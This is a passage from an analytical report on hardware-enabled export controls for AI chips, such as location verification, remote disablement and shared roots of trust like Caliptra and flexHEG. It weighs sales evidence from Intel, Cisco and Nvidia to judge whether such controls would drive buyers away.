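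Intel gave way almost immediately, promising software that would switch the serial number off by default. Several large PC makers also disabled it on the machines they sold. The boycott had no visible effect on Intel's sales, which rose 12% in 1999 to a record $29.4 billion, even though AMD sold rival processors without a serial number. In April 2000, Intel nevertheless said it would leave the number out of its next generation of chips.

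The protest led Intel to drop the Pentium III's serial number, but the company apparently lost few customers. Intel could drop the feature because it had been the company's own idea. A chipmaker under a legal mandate could not calm its customers that way, and the Pentium III case can't show how many customers it would lose.

### Foreign sales after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, about how the agency obtained data from American technology companies. Documents published in 2014 showed that the agency had also intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance tools to it. Foreign governments, privacy groups and the companies protested. John Chambers, who ran the network-equipment maker Cisco, wrote to President Obama that such operations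 would undermine confidence in the industry.

Forecasters expected heavy losses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, assumed American cloud companies would lose 10% to 20% of their foreign market. The lower figure matched a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage could be several times larger, because American customers might leave too and foreign cloud companies might lose business.

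| Source of the figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Castro, August 2013 | $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years | Forecast loss for American cloud companies |
| Staten, August 2013 | Up to $180 billion by 2016 | Forecast loss for cloud and hosting companies, including foreign ones |
| Cisco, quarter to October 2013 | Orders from China down 18% | Actual change, whatever the cause |
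| Brazil's fighter-jet contract, December 2013 | $4.5 billion | A contract that Boeing lost to Sweden's Saab |
| Amazon's cloud business, 2013 to 2016 | Revenue up from $3.1 billion to $12.2 billion | Actual sales in all countries |

The measured figures fall far short of the forecasts, but they can't disprove them, because Amazon's cloud business might have grown even faster without the disclosures, and the company did not publish separate cloud sales for foreign countries. Castro's think tank wrote in 2015 that the losses would probably "far exceed" $35 billion, though it supported this mainly with examples of lost contracts rather than a measured total.

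Cisco's figures show how hard it is to isolate the effect of distrust on orders, even at a single company. An executive said that the disclosures were making customers in China rethink their decisions, and orders from China fell by 18%. But orders from India and Mexico fell by the same percentage, and those from Russia fell by 30%. Some customers in those three countries may also have been angry about surveillance, but weak economies and other ordinary business problems could have reduced orders in all four.

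The clearest losses involved governments. A Brazilian official told Reuters that "the NSA problem ruined it for the Americans" in the fighter-jet competition, although Saab's offer was also cheaper. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with the American phone company Verizon in 2014, citing surveillance as one reason. Reuters found that China's central government had 60 Cisco products on its approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Most of the products added to the list in those years were Chinese, so officials may have used the disclosures to justify a change they already wanted.

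The companies tried to win back trust with new products and procedures. Cisco began shipping some equipment to addresses unconnected with the real customer, to make interception harder. In 2016 Microsoft opened a cloud service in Germany in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018, saying that customers' needs had changed. This suggests that not many German companies feared American access enough to pay for protection.

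### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–22

Nvidia has sold chips with a deliberate restriction. In February 2021 it announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, would detect when someone was using it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Miners had been buying up cards during a shortage, and Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers. It also offered miners a separate line of processors. Miners disliked the limit, and some gamers objected on principle or worried about resale value, but many others welcomed it because it might make cards easier to find.

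In May 2021 Nvidia extended the mining limit to newly made versions of several faster cards and labelled them so buyers would know. The restriction did not visibly reduce demand. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61% in its financial year to January 2022, to about $12.5 billion, while its special mining processors brought in only $550 million. Nvidia left the limit out of its next generation of gaming cards, which went on sale in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

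This case is the closest of the four to a control that slows a chip down, but Nvidia announced it openly, no government could operate it, and most gamers lost nothing. The shortage also hides any loss of customers, because when a miner refused to buy a restricted card, a gamer was usually waiting to take it. None of the four cases shows how customers would react to a chip that a foreign government could stop.

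### Nvidia's sales in China since 2025

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government blocked further sales. It sold none to China in the next quarter. In the quarter to October 2025, after the US government had lifted the ban and Chinese officials had begun discouraging purchases, H20 sales were about $50 million, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That was less than 0.1% of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter, which was $57 billion according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

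Sales then recovered somewhat with the more powerful H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Deliveries were slow. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That revenue was $89 billion, so H200 sales to China were below $890 million.

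Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the figure on 17 November and said the company was no longer shipping the chips. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

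| Quarter ending | Main AI chip that Nvidia could sell to China | Nvidia's sales of it to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20, until April | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | None until the ban ended in July | None |
| October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million |
| April 2026 | H200, with a licence | None assumed in Nvidia's forecast |
| July 2026 | H200, with a licence | Less than $890 million |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips, with a licence | $2.4 billion |
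| January 2027 | H200, with a licence | None assumed in Nvidia's forecast |

Even in their best recent quarter, the three months to October 2026, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported.

The chips delivered so far are also a small part of what Nvidia could have sold. Even at $10,000 each, a low price for an H200, the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong would be worth $6 billion. Nvidia reported at most $3.3 billion from licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October, so it has probably not counted most of the stockpile as sales to China.

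### Chinese chips and the demand for smuggled ones

Chinese chipmakers have gained from Nvidia's difficulties. The market researcher IDC estimated that they supplied about 30% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2024 and about 41% in 2025, with Huawei far ahead of the others. Nvidia's share fell from about 70% to about 55%. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share in China had gone from 95% to zero. He was speaking about its advanced AI chips at that moment, whereas IDC counted many kinds of card over a whole year, including H20s that Nvidia had sold before the American ban. IDC's figures for 2025 predate the H200's arrival, so they don't cover any share Nvidia has since won back.

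A customer who switches to Huawei may distrust Nvidia, or may be unable to get its chips. The market for smuggled chips helps separate these possibilities, because buyers there go to considerable trouble and expense to get Nvidia's products. The Financial Times found in July 2025 that sellers had moved at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months. The CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia the same month.

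Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips more than a year after the summons. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier, according to an unnamed person quoted by AsiaOne. Servers with newer Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

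These prices come from one person's account, and AI companies everywhere wanted more computing power in 2026. But if Chinese companies had stopped wanting Nvidia's chips, sellers would have had to offer discounts. Instead, prices rose while legal imports were very limited, which suggests that buyers wanted more chips than they could get.

The unofficial market probably attracts the buyers who worry least about backdoors. A Chinese ministry that has moved to Huawei for security reasons will not buy there. Prices in that market are therefore better evidence of private companies' attitudes than of the state's. They are also weak evidence of how buyers would respond to location checks, since a buyer of smuggled chips would have an obvious reason to avoid a chip that could reveal its location.

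### What caused the fall in China

Lost trust is only one possible reason for Nvidia's weak sales in China. The Chinese government also wants to build its own chip industry, the US government limits what Nvidia may sell there, and each government can use chip sales as leverage over the other.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies distrust the chips | Companies stop ordering even when they could buy, and unofficial prices fall | Companies placed very large orders, and the price of an H200 server about tripled |
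| Beijing wants to build its own industry | Officials restrict imports most where Chinese chips are good enough | Officials allowed some H200s for training but favoured Chinese chips for running models |
| Washington limits exports | Sales stop when a ban begins and recover when it ends | Sales stopped in April 2025 but barely recovered after the ban ended that July |
| The governments are bargaining | Restrictions change with the state of the talks, although the chips stay the same | The CAC summoned Nvidia days after trade talks, and Washington allowed the H200 after a summit |

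Orders for Nvidia chips are the best evidence against widespread distrust of them among large private companies. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with US export limits.

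Those orders probably overstate real demand. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of them, and a company that expects to receive one card in ten has a reason to order more than it needs. Still, 5% of the 3 million cards ordered is 150,000. A company that believed Washington could spy on it through Nvidia's chips probably would not order any for important work.

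The H200 deliveries support the same conclusion. The H200 and the H20 belong to the same generation, so anyone who believed that Nvidia had hidden a backdoor in the H20 should also suspect the H200. Yet several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, and Beijing had let at least some of these in. Either officials no longer took the suspicion very seriously, or they thought the risk was manageable when private companies used the chips.

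Chinese limits on the H200 seem to have been tighter than American ones. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and 凤凰网 reports a limit of 100,000 chips per company, so the total could have reached a million. The Information reported in July that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run finished AI models and save the H200s for training, which Chinese chips do less well.

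This looks like industrial policy, because it protects Chinese chipmakers where they can compete and allows imports where they can't. A security official might draw a similar line, since chips that run finished models handle customers' questions and documents, but training also exposes valuable material, including the model itself. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before the present dispute. It launched Made in China 2025, a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, a decade before Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act.

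The CAC's reported move against another Nvidia product makes the industrial explanation more likely. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China. Some of the companies had planned to order tens of thousands of them. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips now performed about as well as the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies were allowed to buy.

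US export limits clearly caused the first fall in H20 sales, since sales stopped when the ban began, more than three months before the CAC summoned Nvidia. The limits also explain why Nvidia sells no Blackwell data-centre chips in China. But they cannot explain why H20 sales stayed near zero after July 2025, or why so many H200s remained in Hong Kong.

AMD is a useful comparison because the CAC had not publicly accused it of anything. It reported about $390 million in Chinese sales of its MI308, a chip broadly comparable to the H20, in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia made $50 million from the H20 in the previous quarter. The difference could mean that the accusation hurt Nvidia in particular, through either real distrust or official pressure. But the figures cover different quarters, and AMD's sales were small compared with the $4.6 billion Nvidia had earned from the H20 in early 2025.

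Bargaining is the hardest explanation to test. Both governments have changed their rules around the time of talks, but they hold talks so often that almost any decision will come shortly before or after them. A written deal in which Beijing admitted more Nvidia chips in return for something unrelated to their security would be better evidence, but neither government has published one. Kress refused to explain the latest halt, so bargaining could be behind that too, although Nvidia may have seen no point in shipping more chips while 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

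The CAC could provide another test by publishing the results of an inspection, which it has not done. If it cleared the H20 and Beijing still restricted Nvidia's chips, suspicion of a backdoor would be very unlikely to be the reason. Officials also have not lifted all import limits and let companies choose. If they did, and the companies bought Huawei chips that were slower and no cheaper, distrust would be a good explanation.

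On the available evidence, Beijing's industrial policy explains most of the lost sales since July 2025, and American limits explain most of the earlier ones. Distrust may still have motivated part of Beijing's policy. If so, Nvidia would be right that controls could reduce its sales in China, but the cause would be a government decision rather than thousands of companies choosing not to buy.

### Whether buyers elsewhere have left

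Outside China, Nvidia's sales have risen sharply since it introduced its location software in December 2025. Its data-centre revenue rose 110% year on year in the quarter to October 2026. Revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, the group that includes neoclouds, rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

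This growth shows that merely offering location software did not drive many customers away. But for most of that time, customers who disliked it could decline to install it, which made this a very easy test. Some of the $47.5 billion also came from American companies, which the new rule does not cover, and Nvidia does not say how much came from foreign neoclouds.

Sales figures may not show that customers are leaving, even after the software becomes compulsory, because Nvidia's customers want more chips than it can supply. ABC News describes shortages of memory, manufacturing capacity and the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts together. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 servers in a quarter and customers want 130. If customers who wanted 20 leave because of the location check, Nvidia can still sell all 100. Its revenue would fall only if it lost orders for more than 30.

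The shortage also discourages customers from leaving Nvidia. A Malaysian neocloud that cancels an order may wait a long time for a comparable chip from AMD. It could turn to Huawei, but it would have to adapt code written for Nvidia's chips. If the shortage ends, leaving will become easier, and some neoclouds that accept the software today may reconsider.

The complaints so far are not evidence that buyers have left, and most are about other rules. Richard Rudometkin, the only seller known to have commented on the compulsory software, told Martin he would adopt it if it helped his customers get chips. Some neoclouds may be waiting for Nvidia to announce a start date.

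Nvidia's leadership crisis will make any reaction from buyers harder to interpret. Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned as chief executive 11 days later, amid an investigation that had reportedly begun to unsettle customers. A neocloud that moved to AMD in December might have been avoiding location software, but it might equally have been worried about Nvidia's leadership, the new licence rules or the limit on Chinese customers.

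Individual decisions would be better evidence. A foreign neocloud could announce that it had cancelled an order because of Fleet Intelligence, or a government could exclude chips with compulsory location software from a data centre tender. If GPUs without the software regularly sold for more in Malaysia than otherwise identical ones with it, the price difference would also show how much buyers disliked the software, although smugglers would push up the price too. No such cancellation, exclusion or price difference had become public by 5 December 2026.

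Nvidia's current quarter runs until the end of January 2027, and many of the chips it delivers by then will fill orders placed before the announcement. The first full quarter under the new policy will therefore end in spring 2027 at the earliest.

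## Whether one root of trust can serve both customers and governments

Rather than buy another company's chip, a customer who distrusts a government control could keep the one it has and stop installing updates or using the chip's security features, which might leave its data less safe than before. This risk is greatest if a government function arrives in the same firmware as ordinary security fixes, because the customer cannot refuse the function without losing the fixes. The risk is small if the function is separate software that only collects signed answers from the chip. A root of trust can therefore probably serve both customers and governments, as long as governments cannot use it to stop the chip or force changes to its firmware.

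### The repurposing argument

Critics of the Chip Security Act have made parts of this argument separately. In full, it has four steps:

1. Customers accept a root of trust because it protects them, and because they or suppliers they have chosen control it.
2. A government function lets someone else use it, even against the customer's wishes.
3. Customers who distrust that outsider refuse firmware updates, turn off attestation or buy other chips.
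4. Known flaws then stay open and doctored firmware goes unnoticed, so security gets worse, including for people who never objected.

The claim about why customers accept the hardware is only partly right, because people already use security hardware that enforces other people's rules. CNAS (2024) cites the iPhone, whose hardware prevents owners from installing unauthorised apps, and video games that use a security chip in the player's computer to stop cheating. Confidential computing likewise protects a cloud tenant against the company that owns the GPU. But in these cases people chose to deal with the company that sets the rules, and they get something in return. A Malaysian neocloud never chose to deal with the US Commerce Department, though it might accept a location check in exchange for faster export licences.

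A government function gives an outsider some use of the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from attackers, whereas here the users themselves might be the attackers. The customer loses more if the outsider can stop the chip than if the outsider only receives a signed answer.

There is much less evidence that customers would give up security in response. Past disputes suggest that some would buy other products, mainly governments and people with an easy alternative. The nearest examples of customers refusing updates come from consumer products. In September 2016, a restriction in HP's firmware made many HP printers start rejecting other companies' ink cartridges. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned HP that customers would learn to distrust its security updates, but this was a prediction and did not show that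 anyone had stopped installing them. When Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed its limit on cryptocurrency mining, miners who wanted to keep mining without the limit had to avoid later drivers and any security fixes in them.

No cloud company is known to have turned off attestation to avoid a government check, and one that did could lose the customers who care most about security. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud stops its GPUs from producing attestation reports so that nobody can confirm their location. A hospital that rents those GPUs can no longer confirm that they run genuine firmware, so it withholds its patient records and probably moves to another provider. An owner without outside tenants would lose less by turning attestation off.

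If customers did refuse updates or attestation, their security would suffer. But a government function could do harm even if every customer accepted it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that existing security components, which were designed with other threats in mind, would become much more attractive targets. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that older chips could keep a flaw in the mechanism long after newer chips were free of it. These warnings are easier to support than the prediction that customers would refuse.

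### Trust in the hardware and trust in its controller

A customer has to trust that the chip works as its maker describes, and also that whoever controls it will not misuse that control. Someone can have the first kind of trust without the second. In DQIndia, for example, Mike Flynn objects to location checks required by governments but not to commercial ones. The software could be identical in both cases, so his objection is about who controls the checks.

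Openness can greatly increase trust in the hardware. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2025) reports that independent firms formally verify each release of Caliptra, meaning they prove mathematically that the design has certain properties. The project also publishes its test results with the code. The design is small enough to study closely. The whole subsystem has about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. A gate takes only a few transistors, so Caliptra is tiny compared with the rest of an AI chip.

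Publishing a design does not prove that a factory built it faithfully. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing the images with the published design. They also suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. They note, however, that using more suppliers may increase the risk that one compromised processor could sabotage the chip.

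Auditors can also examine only what a company lets them see. One processor inside an Nvidia GPU has full access to the rest of the GPU, and Nvidia keeps most of its security firmware closed. Even after a perfect audit of an open root of trust, customers would have to trust Nvidia's claims about much of the chip.

An audit is less help to a customer who distrusts whoever controls the system. Suppose a licensing system's published code stops a chip whenever the Commerce Department has not signed the chip's license renewal. Auditors could check every line and confirm that Commerce is able to stop a neocloud's chips, but they could not tell the neocloud whether Commerce would do so.

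If the firmware can only sign a challenge, the controller cannot use it to stop the chip unless someone changes the firmware. The customer's trust therefore depends largely on who can make that change.

Some supporters of location checks have also written about stronger controls. IAPS says that regulators might in future lock down or throttle chips in restricted locations, once chips have the necessary mechanisms. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how ordinary security features could become a condition of export and later help enforce international limits on AI development. Governments would have to choose each of these steps and may never do so, but a buyer who worries that a location check will lead to remote disablement can point to published proposals.

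### Four ways to add a government function

How much control customers would keep depends on where designers put the function.

| Design | What the customer can see | What the customer can refuse | What the customer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside software that uses the existing attestation key | The software's code, if published, and a sample of what it sends | The software, though it may then lose access to new chips | That the software cannot control the chip, but not how recipients use the data |
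| New firmware in the root of trust | That the firmware has changed, and what it does if the maker publishes the code | Only the whole update, including its security fixes | That the chip runs the approved version |
| A separate processor beside the chip | The published design and the rules it enforces | Everything or almost nothing, depending on who sets the rules | The code and, by taking sample devices apart, the hardware |
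| Inspections only | What the inspectors do | Entry to the site, at the risk of losing export licences | Nothing new in the chip to verify |

Fleet Intelligence is an example of outside software. CAIS Action Fund argues that a location check built this way introduces no new hardware vulnerabilities. The program might have flaws, but an owner could eliminate them by removing it, which would leave the root of trust unchanged. A neocloud that refused the program could still install every firmware update, so this design poses the least risk to ordinary security.

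The root of trust's firmware could also help check a chip's location. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, a maker of security processors describes adding this check to the start-up process. The chip would exchange authenticated messages with trusted servers as it started, and the measurements would show, to a limited degree, that it was in North America rather than north-east Asia. Start-up is a sensible time to check because anyone who moves a chip has to unplug it first.

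But this would put networking code in the part of the chip that everything else relies on, and a flaw in that code could expose the root of trust to attacks over the internet. A chipmaker could also turn the check into a lock fairly easily, by preventing the chip from starting in the wrong place. Customers could avoid the function only by keeping their old firmware. Many chips have rollback protection, which blocks older versions, so a customer who installed the update might be unable to go back. The repurposing argument is strongest here, because refusing the government's function would mean refusing security fixes.

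The separate processor comes from the flexHEG proposal, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned both flexHEG reports. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that stood between the chip and the outside world. If a company wanted to prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, the guarantee processors would measure the work on every chip, combine their results and sign a certificate that the total was below the limit. Outsiders would not learn the exact total or see the model, and the owner could decide whether to show anyone the certificate.

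Petrie and colleagues also describe versions that enforce rules, which the owner alone or a group of states might set. A customer could inspect this processor more thoroughly than anything in today's chips, but might also have more to fear from it, since it could monitor and block everything going in or out. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and propose reducing the danger by requiring several major states to approve every rule.

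The same proposal argues that a version limited to verification would give states no coercive power they don't already have. The device itself would not stop anyone's work, but a state could still demand a certificate and punish an owner who refused to provide one.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install a firmware update every three months or block the chip from operating. This would deliver security fixes promptly, but it would take away much of the owner's freedom to refuse. Whoever signed the updates could stop the chip by withholding them, as if the owner held a three-month operating licence. The designers are more careful about the enclosure, which might permanently disable the chip if it detected tampering. They would keep that system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

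Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work to displace other chips in the most advanced AI development. A processor added to existing chips could arrive sooner. They roughly guess that customers would ordinarily find an extra cost of 1–2% burdensome, or 5% if regulations required the hardware.

Inspections avoid the repurposing argument because they don't involve the root of trust, but they can be more intrusive than a signal from the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up security cameras, whereas a remote check might reveal only a chip's general location. A cloud company with secretive customers might well prefer the remote check.

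### What a government function would mean for Caliptra

A chipmaker could probably build a location check around Caliptra without changing it. CHIPS Alliance's specification allows other parts of a chip to request signatures from Caliptra, and a location check needs little more than that. Building the check into Caliptra itself would affect far more companies, because the project intends adopters to use its code unmodified.

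A small chipmaker could use a shared root of trust to satisfy regulators without developing its own mechanism, and would split the cost of testing with larger companies. Its customers could read the code. The June 2026 amendment from Huizenga (2026) would have Commerce develop incentives for "industry-wide incorporation" of chip security mechanisms, and a shared root of trust would be an obvious place for such a mechanism.

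Other adopters of Caliptra would get nothing from a function for enforcing American export controls. Caliptra is also meant for ordinary processors and storage drives, and the drive makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm helped to develop its new system for managing encryption keys, according to Bryankel. The Chip Security Act is about AI chips, so a drive maker would have to explain to customers why its product contained that function. The company would also be exposed to any flaw in it.

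The function would also fit badly with some of Caliptra's design choices. Its designers did not try to protect against attackers who open the chip's package, as a foreign laboratory might do to fake a location. They let a new owner give the chip a fresh identity and tried to rely as little as possible on the permanent one from the factory, which a regulator would need to follow the chip through several resales. Owners can also require their own signature on Caliptra's firmware, so a government that wanted to add a function after the sale would have to get the owner's agreement or remove that protection.

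Agreement among the companies might be difficult too. Caliptra's major technical decisions need the support of three of its four founders, so Nvidia could not block a government function alone, but it could with AMD, Google or Microsoft. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists Futurewei, Huawei's research company in the United States, and the Shanghai chip-design company VeriSilicon among the core members of CHIPS Alliance, but neither has a vote on these decisions.

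A company that disliked the result could remove the function and continue with its own version, because CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra under a licence that lets anyone copy and change the code. The company would have to arrange its own audits, and it might lose the right to use the Caliptra name, because the founders also control the trademark. It might also lose sales to Microsoft and Google, which SemiAnalysis expected to require Caliptra in the chips they bought. A company with many Chinese customers might still think a separate version worthwhile.

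A less drastic option would be to use the standard Caliptra and put the government function elsewhere in the chip. If many companies made their own versions instead, cloud companies would again have to assess a different root of trust in every product, which is the problem they created Caliptra to solve.

So far only researchers, such as Petrie and colleagues, seem to have suggested giving Caliptra such a role. The Caliptra project seems to have taken no public position on location checks or remote disablement. Among its founders, only Nvidia seems to have spoken out under its own name, although the Semiconductor Industry Association also represents AMD, according to NBC News. CHIPS Alliance announced sessions for an October 2026 industry summit, with speakers from all four founders, on engineering subjects such as device identity and key distribution. The companies may have stayed silent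 because nobody has asked them to add anything.

### Safeguards

O'Gara and colleagues say that chips should ideally share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Consent means little if an owner who refuses cannot buy more chips. A more practical rule would let the owner start each check and read the result before sending it. An owner who never sent a result would attract attention, but no data would leave the building without the owner's knowledge.

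Published code would help the owner confirm this. If other people can compile the source code into exactly the firmware the chipmaker distributes, the owner can compare that firmware's fingerprint with the one in the chip's attestation report. Chip designers may worry that publication would expose trade secrets or weaknesses, so O'Gara and colleagues would publish only the mechanism, not the rest of the chip's design.

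A location check also needs to keep very little data. To show that a GPU in Malaysia has not gone to China, a server could record the chip's identity, the date and that it passed, then delete the timings. Temperature and power data could go to a separate maintenance service that the owner could decline. Congress could also limit how long Commerce keeps the records that the Chip Security Act would allow, and what else it may use them for.

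Customers might want to run the landmark servers themselves, so that neither Nvidia nor a government received the raw data. But a dishonest customer could put a server in Shenzhen next to its smuggled GPUs and register it as being in Kuala Lumpur. Every chip would then reply quickly enough to pass. CSET's proposal for a certified third party avoids this problem. An honest customer could still run a second server to check the official results. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of about $25,000 a year per server, which a neocloud with thousands of GPUs could easily afford. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google rents to anyone.

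None of these measures would prevent a government from adding remote disablement later. Congress could forbid Commerce to require or use it, which would go further than the present clause saying that the Act does not call for a kill switch. But a later Congress could repeal the ban, and foreign buyers would have no say in that. Beijing in particular is unlikely to rely on an American law for protection.

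A legal ban would be more convincing if the chip also made disablement hard to add. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to a government mechanism unless several countries had approved it. Requiring the owner's signature on firmware, as Caliptra can, would protect a neocloud more directly, because the neocloud could accept a location check today and still reject firmware that would let Washington stop its chips. The chipmaker would have to release security fixes separately from such firmware, or the neocloud would again have to either accept disablement or go without the fixes.
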